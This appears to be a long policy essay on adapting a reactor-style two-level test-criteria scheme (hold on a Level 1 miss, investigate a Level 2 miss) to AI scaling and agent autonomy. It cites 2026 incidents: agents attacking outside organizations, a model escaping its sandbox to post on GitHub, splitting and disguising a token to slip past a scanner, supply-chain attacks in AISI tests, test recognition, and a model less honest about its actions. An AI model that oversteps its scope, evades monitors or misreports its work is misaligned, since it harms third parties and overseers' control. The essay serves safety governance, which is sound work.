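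None of the policies and proposals discussed below sorts test criteria into two levels as General Electric did. Some people draw more general lessons from other industries. For example, the Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* quotes industry figures who favour international rules and accident investigations like aviation's. General Electric's scheme addresses the narrower problem of what to do next when a test gives a bad result.

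### The argument for two levels

The case for using the scheme on scale steps has four premises:

1. Developers can divide an increase in scale into stages and stop between them.
2. At each stage, they can measure how far a model departs from what they required or expected.
3. A hold limits the harm that a bad model can do.
4. A retest can show that the developers have fixed the problem.

If all four are true, developers can write their criteria before each step, hold after a Level 1 miss until a retest succeeds, and investigate a Level 2 miss while work continues. If they cannot stage the increase or measure the deviation, a hold will not start in time. If a hold doesn't limit harm, it achieves little, and if no retest can show a fix, nobody can say when the hold should end. Developers must also be willing to accept the delays from holds, which is harder when their competitors keep going.

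### Capability thresholds and acceptance criteria

Most developers' policies rely on capability thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are. In its main example, the capability is walking a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon.

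A model crosses a capability threshold when it poses a new danger, even if it is doing exactly what its developers intended. It fails an acceptance criterion when it departs from what they required or expected. Limerick had both kinds of limit. It needed a new licence to go above 5 percent power, however well the earlier tests had gone, and each test had its own criteria.

Suppose a developer predicts that a new model will solve 60 percent of a set of hacking problems and chooses a Level 2 range of 50 to 70 percent. The developer's policy puts the capability threshold at 80 percent. Under Level 1, the model must not attack any computer outside the exercise.

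| Hypothetical result | Capability threshold | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 62 percent, stays inside the exercise | Not crossed | Met | Met |
| Solves 75 percent, stays inside the exercise | Not crossed | Met | Missed |
| Solves 62 percent, attacks an outside computer | Not crossed | Missed | Met |
| Solves 84 percent, stays inside the exercise | Crossed | Met | Missed |

If the developer had predicted 85 percent in the last case, the model would have crossed the threshold without missing any criterion. The result of 75 percent is below the threshold, but the prediction was wrong by 15 points, and the developer may be using the same method to predict when a later model will cross 80 percent. A policy with only a capability threshold would not require anyone to find out why the prediction was wrong.

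A Level 2 criterion of this kind needs a written prediction. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that before a large training run, developers tell the public or trusted partners what capability they expect and whether the model will approach a risk threshold. If developers also gave a range for the expected capability, outsiders could check the result against it.

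### What a crossed threshold triggers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

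High and Critical describe how dangerous a model could be, so they don't correspond to Level 2 and Level 1. Reactor testing can normally continue after a Level 2 miss, but a High rating can block a model's release even if every test result matches the prediction.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to promise to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under that rule, the same test result could lead to a pause in one month and not in another, depending on the size of Anthropic's lead.

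Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds meant to warn before a model reaches a dangerous level. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies, reaching an alert threshold leads to a response plan, which internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve. The threshold therefore determines who must respond, but much of the response is decided only after it is reached.

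Earlier policies had firmer language on stopping. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, covered these three developers in an edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all of them set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later reviewed twelve developers and criticised them for discretionary wording and for putting off the details. The NRC made a similar complaint in 1991, when General Electric did not specify the response to a missed criterion and left it for the owner's future manual.

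### Three stoppages in 2026

In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI's AI agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in RL training of the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned RL run remained on hold until 28 August.

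Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

Then, in late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission.

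| | OpenAI's August pause | Anthropic's paused environments | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Agents attacked an outside company, and Astra might be Critical | Models had broken into outside organizations | Model was less honest and less restrained than its predecessor |
| Was the response fixed beforehand? | Partly | Probably not | Probably not |
| What stopped | Some RL training, some running of models, and the largest run | Some hacking tests and riskier training | Release |
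| What continued | Smaller runs, evaluations and product work | Training in other environments | Use of the same base model for new RL runs |
| Who could allow the work to resume? | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI's response to Astra came closest to following a rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI cited no rule setting the length or scope of its two-week pause, and it said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said new safety and security requirements were in place when the largest run restarted, but did not name who had approved the restart. At Limerick, the written procedure included the plant manager's final approval.

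The Hugging Face attack would be a Level 1 miss under any sensible set of criteria. GPT-6.1 Astra's results are harder to classify. A decline from the previous model resembles a Level 2 miss, because it departs from expected performance. But cancelling the release would fit either level, since Limerick's staff had to resolve even Level 2 misses before the plant could move to the next plateau. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. A company with written criteria could have said which limit the model had missed and by how much.

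### Can developers scale up in stages?

In some ways, staging is easier for an AI model than for a reactor. Developers can stop a training run and keep a saved copy of the model, which, unlike a reactor after shutdown, has no decay heat to remove. They can also open access gradually, as OpenAI planned to do by giving Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before other security specialists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by the company's own staff, and outside release. The company now requires a safety review before a model goes from one stage to the next.

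A developer also has no later stage to control if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot take them back. Premise 1 holds for a model that customers reach through the developer's own servers, but not after an open release.

Training poses a different problem because a new ability may appear between tests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a discussion of the company's first draft, says the draft required tests at least every time training doubled its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). Anthropic's first policy allowed a fourfold increase between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for the smaller step, citing research in which models became able to learn from examples in their instructions over a fivefold increase in compute.

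If developers tested at every doubling of compute, two or three tests would fall within a fivefold increase. With fourfold steps, one or two would. If an ability emerged over only a threefold increase, tests at fourfold steps would have about a one-in-five chance of missing that range, and the developers would first see the ability when it was complete. Smaller steps reduce the surprise but don't remove it, and compute is only a rough measure, since better RL or better tools can change what a model can do with little extra compute.

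### Can developers measure a deviation?

Some properties of a model, such as perplexity, are fairly predictable. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Developers can often extrapolate perplexity from smaller training runs, so the predicted range would make a good Level 2 criterion. A result outside that range might be a sign of faulty data or a mistake in the training program. But perplexity does not show whether a model will deceive its users or attack an outside computer.

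Capabilities are harder to measure. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before Astra. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours when attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

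If a developer had promised to hold at 40 hours, Sol would have been far below the limit under one scoring rule and far above it under the other, and the developer could have chosen the rule after seeing the results. The upper estimate for Sol is about 24 times the lower one, while the flow meter in the hypothetical pump test was accurate to within 2.5 percent.

Which scoring rule is better depends on the purpose. A customer who wants to know how much useful work the model can do should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking might count it as success, because getting around a test's rules can take skill. Cheating could also have a separate criterion that limits how often it may happen. At WNP-2, the criterion for scram time specified when the seven seconds began. A usable AI criterion would have to be just as specific about the tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring.

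Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, distinguishes reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) from validity (whether they capture what matters). A developer could make time horizon measurements reliable by always using the same scoring rule, but they might still be a poor indicator of danger. Her analysis, mainly of Anthropic's first policy, also found that developers had not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds. Engineers derive a reactor's pressure limit from the strength of steel and a model of the accident, but AI developers have no comparably tested way to derive a safe time horizon.

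Unlike a pump, which runs the same way whether or not engineers are measuring it, an AI model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's advice to track this and set limits that block further training. Such limits are useful, but they depend on detecting when a model recognizes a test, which may not show in its written reasoning.

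Premise 2 is therefore strongest for events that somebody can verify directly, such as a connection to a computer outside the test. Developers could write Level 1 criteria for such events now. General capability measures suit Level 2 better, at least until developers and evaluators agree on how to score them.

### Does a hold limit the harm?

Shutting a model down completely would keep it from attacking anyone unless someone stole it, but would also prevent the safety tests that developers need to end the hold. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let individual jobs resume as they met new security requirements, and moved safety work to the new systems first. This resembles a reactor hold, in which compatible tests continue. Pausing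 only training would not have been enough, because the agents did the damage during a test.

Perry's rule requires earlier tests to support a hold condition. OpenAI's choice of smaller runs would have been hard to justify under that rule, because the attack had just shown that OpenAI's test environments were unsafe. The company therefore had to make them safer first, with better isolation and more monitoring.

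Those improvements left some gaps. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model found a hole in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. TechSpot also reported that the kill switch failed. Reactor operators can test the scram system at low power and watch the control rods go in. If developers rely on a switch to enforce a Level 1 hold, they need to test it on a running system before every scale step.

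Detection also takes time. Under monitoring rules announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Like a Level 1 criterion, this rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. An agent can still do a great deal in an hour, so the pause limits further harm more than the first harm.

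False alarms are also a bigger problem here than in a reactor startup with a few dozen tests. If a training run included a million agent sessions and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would have 100 false alarms to clear. They might get used to dismissing them, as Vaughan described at NASA. Requiring two monitors to agree, as Perry did with some instruments, would help, but staff would not be alerted to an attack that either monitor missed.

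For a model already in public use, holding at the current scale may be the wrong response because, as with Vermont Yankee's steam dryer, the harm can continue during a hold. If criminals are already getting help from a released model, barring new users would not remove their access. A Level 1 response would then have to include withdrawing the model, restricting what it can do or returning to an earlier version.

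### Can a retest show that the problem is fixed?

OpenAI did run tests based on the failure. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face attack and set up fake targets to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the fake targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra was less likely to attack in those conditions. But Astra had not taken part in the original attack, so the result did not show that OpenAI had fixed the models that did.

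Finding no attempts in a limited number of tests also does not rule out rare failures. If a model made no attempt in 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were one in 10,000, 100 tests would have only about a 1 percent chance of showing any attempt, but a million sessions would include about 100. A retest that finds no attempts is therefore more convincing when the failure was common before the repair.

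Training a model on a test it failed makes the retest weaker, because the model may learn to avoid that particular failure without becoming safer elsewhere. Developers should therefore keep some tests away from the people who do the training. OpenAI took another approach after pausing staff access to a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

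A repair to a reactor leaves most of the plant unchanged, so engineers can often limit the retest to one system. Retraining a model, however, can change behaviour that developers didn't mean to change. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse on deception and on staying within its authority. A successful retest therefore applies only to the version tested. After another round of RL, developers would have to repeat all the Level 1 tests, even those the earlier version passed.

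### Competition and outside evaluators

A developer that holds may lose customers to one that continues, while other people would bear much of the harm from continuing. In the earlier cost model, the more a hold costs, the more likely a real fault must be to justify it. A developer that counts only its own losses would also underestimate the harm from a fault, and so would continue for even longer.

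There is evidence that schedules have had this effect. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes emails from two OpenAI employees who worried about poor monitoring of models during testing. Executives replied, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took security concerns seriously but needed to move faster.

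Competition did not prevent the later pauses, though. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI accepted delays and what it called "great cost". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside estimates that the computing for its investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. But OpenAI had just suffered a public failure, so continuing would have been unusually damaging to its reputation. Holding would be harder after a Level 1 miss that nobody outside the company had noticed.

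Outside evaluators could notice such a miss. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. If the criteria were in writing, the evaluators could check whether a developer had changed the scoring after a bad result. They might also see several small misses that different teams had treated separately. Internal auditors could do some of this, but in the review of twelve developers' frameworks, seven scored zero for involving them.

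These evaluators would have less power than the NRC, which can order a plant to stop. Voluntary evaluators depend on the developer for access and can mainly report or object. Existing law does not clearly provide the power to stop a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released and to some it uses internally. A hold during a training run would still depend largely on the company.

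### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use safety cases for decisions about development as well as release.

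According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the case would cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case would prepare a dissent report looking for flaws, and the training team would have to answer it. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case. Any one of them could veto the run, a power that no single member of Limerick's review committee had.

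Under the proposal, a training run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If staff discover a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, they must start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. Both rules resemble a Level 1 hold, although acknowledging an alert is easier than showing that it was false.

The two levels would complement a safety case, which explains in advance why a run should be safe. A Level 1 criterion would identify a result that contradicts something the case depends on, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment. A Level 2 criterion would identify an unexpected result that does not undermine the case. Without that distinction, staff might rewrite the case after every unexpected result, or never rewrite it.

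OpenAI calls the safety case a goal to work towards, and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as capabilities grow. The guidelines cover only RL training and leave approval inside the company. The three people with vetoes are all senior managers, so they may feel the same pressure to release a model. Mowshowitz would also let the board and technical staff stop a training run.

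A common standard would put the first developer to stop at less of a disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from December, reports that OpenAI wants developers to agree on successive capability limits and to show that their safeguards work before passing each one. The company suggests using perplexity and other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI has not yet proposed a specific limit or a way to pass that check.

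## Two levels of criteria for the autonomy of AI agents

An autonomy step is an increase in what an AI agent may do without human approval, such as running programs, spending money or contacting outsiders. A company can take such a step without training a new model or adding users. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role the user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. A company can therefore keep a capable agent at a low level until it has evidence to support a higher one, and it can often reverse a step quickly by changing permissions.

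### A coding agent in three steps

This hypothetical example uses invented figures. A company uses an agent to maintain its online booking software. At Step 1, the agent proposes changes and engineers decide which to apply. At Step 2, it edits and runs the software in a test environment, a copy of the system with no real customers. At Step 3, it releases changes to customers without waiting for approval.

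| | Step 1: proposes changes | Step 2: edits in a test environment | Step 3: releases software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 criterion | Agent changes nothing outside its own draft | Agent acts only inside the test environment | Agent releases only the booking software, and only after it passes every automatic check |
| Level 2 criterion | Engineers correct 17 to 23 percent of proposals (forecast: 20) | Engineers correct 6 to 10 percent of edits (forecast: 8) | Engineers reverse or repair 1 to 3 percent of releases (forecast: 2) |
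| After a Level 1 miss | Engineers suspend the agent | Agent returns to Step 1 | Releases stop automatically and the agent returns to Step 2 |
| After a Level 2 miss | Agent continues while engineers investigate | Agent continues, but Step 3 waits for an explanation | Agent continues while engineers investigate |
| Retest after a Level 1 fix | The failed task, then 300 clean tasks | The failed task, then 3,000 clean tasks | The failed task, then 30,000 clean tasks, mostly simulated |

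At every step, the Level 1 rule is that the agent takes no action outside its authorized scope. The scope changes between steps, so editing a shared file violates the rule at Step 1 but is routine at Step 2.

Engineers check the correction rate after every 1,000 tasks. If the forecast is right, chance alone will put the rate outside the Level 2 range only about 2 percent of the time. A rate below the range also counts as a miss, because it may mean the reviewers have stopped reading carefully. After engineers explain a Level 2 miss and adjust something, they check the rate again over the next 1,000 tasks.

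Suppose engineers correct 13 percent of the agent's edits at Step 2. The agent has missed a Level 2 criterion, and the cause could be harder tasks or a new programming library that the model handles badly. The next month they correct 8 percent, as forecast, but the agent finds a password in a file and uses it to log in to the live customer database. It has then missed a Level 1 criterion, even if it changed nothing in the database.

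Engineers can judge such cases only if the scope is in writing. In July 2026, agents in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, acted against outside people and organizations. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI had also turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools. AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but a list of forbidden systems can't name everything on the internet. A safer rule lists what the agent may access and forbids everything else.

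### How much clean experience a step needs

Suppose an agent breaks its Level 1 criterion with probability *p* on each task, independently of the other tasks. The chance of a clean record over *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small *p* the solution is about 3/*n*, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate after *n* tasks with no violation. The last column assumes the agent does 200 tasks a day.

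| Rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |

Three thousand clean tasks are less reassuring than they may sound, because an agent that broke its limits once in 1,000 tasks would do so about every five days at this pace. That rate might be tolerable in a test environment but would be alarming in an agent that releases software to customers, so the retest at Step 3 is ten times as long.

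Related tasks weaken the evidence. Suppose the 3,000 tasks come from 100 projects with 30 tasks each, and the correlation between outcomes within a project is 0.2. Statisticians divide the number of tasks by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2, or 6.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 440 independent tasks. The upper bound is then about 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Violations also cluster. In AISI's July incident, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that AISI cautioned against counting these as 19 independent breaches, since most came from one agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5.

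A record with no known violations may still include some that nobody noticed. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public drug spending gained unauthorized access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The task would have counted as clean for nearly eight weeks. If monitoring catches only half of all violations, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and a company needs 6,000 apparently clean tasks to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

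### The UK institute's tests of out-of-scope actions

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that AISI built after the July incident to see how often other models would do something similar. The researchers gave models a hacking challenge with a specified target, a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, and internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Another AI model generated the response to every command, so no action reached a real system. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, ran each one five times, and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

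The researchers were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker slips malicious code into outside software that the target might install. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code in 29 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 percent. GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, never tried. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to open a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

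In the coding example, these results would be Level 1 misses that the company found before giving the agent any real access. They also support using a written scope. In the ten scenarios where Astra most often went out of bounds, the researchers added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This is a large improvement, but 8 percent is still far too high for an agent with real access.

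Approval needs equally clear rules. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs. It always got the same automated reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and treated it as permission in 44 percent of runs. At Steps 1 and 2, approval should therefore come from a person and name the action, so a generic message to carry on should not count.

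The three OpenAI models also show why a clean record does not carry over to a new model. A company that had watched GPT-5.5 complete thousands of tasks without an attack would have had little warning that Astra might attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* and found a likely reason. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, such as being unable to open an account. When Astra stopped short, it mostly wrote that the attack was out of scope or harmful. An agent that stays within bounds because it can't get out may behave differently once it runs on a more capable model.

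The company should therefore restart the count whenever it changes the model, but a model may be replaced before a long count is finished. AISI published its Astra results on 28 September, according to UK AISI's list of posts. By the start of December, about nine weeks later, it was reporting on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). At 200 tasks a day, nine weeks is enough to rule out a rate of about 1 in 4,000. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company would have to run more tasks in parallel or keep the old model at Step 3 while the new one moves up from Step 1.

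A test can overstate or understate the danger a model poses. In 89 percent of Astra's runs in the eight-model study, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its commands were fake. If Astra attacked more readily because it took the targets to be fake, the test overstates the danger. Newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and this generally led them not to attack, so the test may understate the danger they pose.

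Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attempted to deliver an attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether newer Anthropic models were safer or just better at recognizing the test. Even without that problem, zero attempts in only 100 scenarios would put the upper bound on the rate of attempts at about 3 percent.

OpenAI's own results for Astra were more favourable. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, while in AISI's tests it attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI used ordinary coding work and AISI used hard challenges in which every legitimate route had failed. OpenAI's tasks are closer to the booking company's daily work, but the agent will sometimes get stuck, so the company should also test it on tasks with no permitted solution.

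Asking a model about its rules is a poor substitute for such a test. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the July incident and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that Mythos 5's target, a software maintainer, was a real person. As they added more, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample. After they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

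### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

The closest real case to a Level 1 response for an agent is OpenAI's suspension of its model for long tasks. A limited group of staff had been using the model under monitoring, and OpenAI's July 2026 account describes what went wrong. After the suspension, OpenAI tested the model by replaying past failures.

In one case, staff told the model to post the results of a programming contest only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox (the sealed environment it ran in) and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a kind of password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when it needed them. OpenAI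 observed that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI then paused access to the model. A hold would have let staff keep using the model for tasks that didn't depend on the sandbox, and a return to an earlier step could have let it propose actions for staff to carry out. A full stop was stricter than either, but it was reasonable because OpenAI's tests had not covered this kind of failure and nobody could yet say which tasks were safe.

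During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. The replay then retested the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI noted that the model would not necessarily repeat the same bad action in every replay, so a clean replay could be luck. Even after twenty clean replays, for example, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of the bad action in any one replay would be about 14 percent.

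In one of the supposedly minor actions that the safeguards missed, the model tried and failed to enter other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The first action would violate a Level 1 criterion that forbids any action outside the authorized scope. OpenAI accepted these results and restored limited access, so in effect its standard was no serious violations. Limerick's rule would have required the model to meet the original criterion, or the designers to agree to a new one.

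Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. That is encouraging, but without the number of sessions, nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the rate of such attempts.

### Harm before a hold

A hold begins only after an agent misses a criterion, and by then a single action may already have done permanent damage. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as warning that agents' autonomy makes it "harder for humans to intervene before failures cause harm". Even the harmless GitHub post had effects that OpenAI could not undo. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

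People may also be slow to act on an alarm. Mediafax reports that on 20 September 2026, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions. The monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

For this reason, an agent needs something like a scram as well as a Level 1 criterion. At Step 3, the release system should reject any software that is not on the agent's list and suspend the agent's access without waiting for a person. After the September incident, OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent that kind of access on its own. If each block failed once in 100 attempts, and for unrelated reasons, both would fail together once in 10,000.

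The company can also make mistakes easier to reverse, for example by releasing each change to 1 percent of customers first and keeping the old version ready. Actions that can't be reversed, such as deleting the last backup or publishing private data, should need a person's approval however long the agent has gone without a mistake.

Automatic stops require monitoring, and OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). AISI warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

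A poorly written criterion can also defeat a working monitor. In some of the cases OpenAI found in September, the review of an alert treated an agent's failure to get information as a sign that it had not reached the outside service, although the agent had sent requests. A Level 1 criterion should therefore cover attempts, whether or not they succeed.

### Disruption to users

Withdrawing permissions can hurt the people who rely on the agent. If the agent in the example makes 40 releases a day and an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each one, a return to Step 2 adds ten hours of review a day. A company that cut its reviewers after moving to Step 3 would have nobody to do it. Stopping the agent partway through a job can also do damage, for instance if it has moved only half the customer records to a new database.

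The reactor rules suggest two ways to limit the disruption. First, they allow tests compatible with a hold to continue. Similarly, an agent that released the wrong software could lose permission to release software but keep editing in the test environment. Second, the rules require a suitable hold condition, so the company should decide in advance how to finish or undo each kind of job that an automatic stop might interrupt. It also needs to keep enough reviewers to run the previous step, and to practise returning to it.

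Frequent false alarms would still tempt users to get rid of the alarm. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and later tuned it to interrupt people less. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can review what happened and let the model continue. That works for minor alerts, but the user is a poor judge of a possible Level 1 miss because they want the task finished. A colleague with no stake in the task should make that decision.

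### Repeated Level 2 misses

Every copy of an agent runs the same model, so one fault can affect all of them at once. If 20 teams use the agent, each may see a correction rate slightly outside its range, investigate it separately and keep using the agent. Limerick's carry-over rule had the same weakness.

A simple remedy is to treat several Level 2 misses in the same period as a Level 1 miss. Suppose each of the 20 teams gives the agent 1,000 tasks a month at Step 2, and the company returns every team to Step 1 if three or more miss Level 2 in one month. If each team has a 2 percent chance of a false miss, false misses alone would trigger this rule in about 0.7 percent of months, or about once every 12 years. If a shared fault raised each team's chance of a miss to 25 percent, the company would have a 91 percent chance of returning every team to Step 1 in the first month.

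Those figures assume that the false misses are independent, but they might not be. For example, a busy holiday season could give every team harder tasks at once and trigger a hold even if nothing is wrong with the agent. Engineers could probably identify such a cause within days, so the hold should be short.

The rule can miss a smaller fault. If the true correction rate rose from 8 to 9 percent everywhere, most teams would stay within their range of 6 to 10 percent. Over 20,000 tasks, though, a combined rate of 9 percent would be well beyond what chance could explain. Somebody therefore has to check the combined rate as well as each team's.

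The rule should also apply over time. If engineers trace a Level 2 miss to a cause, report that they have fixed it, and then find the same cause behind another miss, the fix has failed and the company should hold. The company has to choose these limits before the misses occur. Otherwise staff can find a reason to accept each miss, as NASA's engineers did with the eroded rings.
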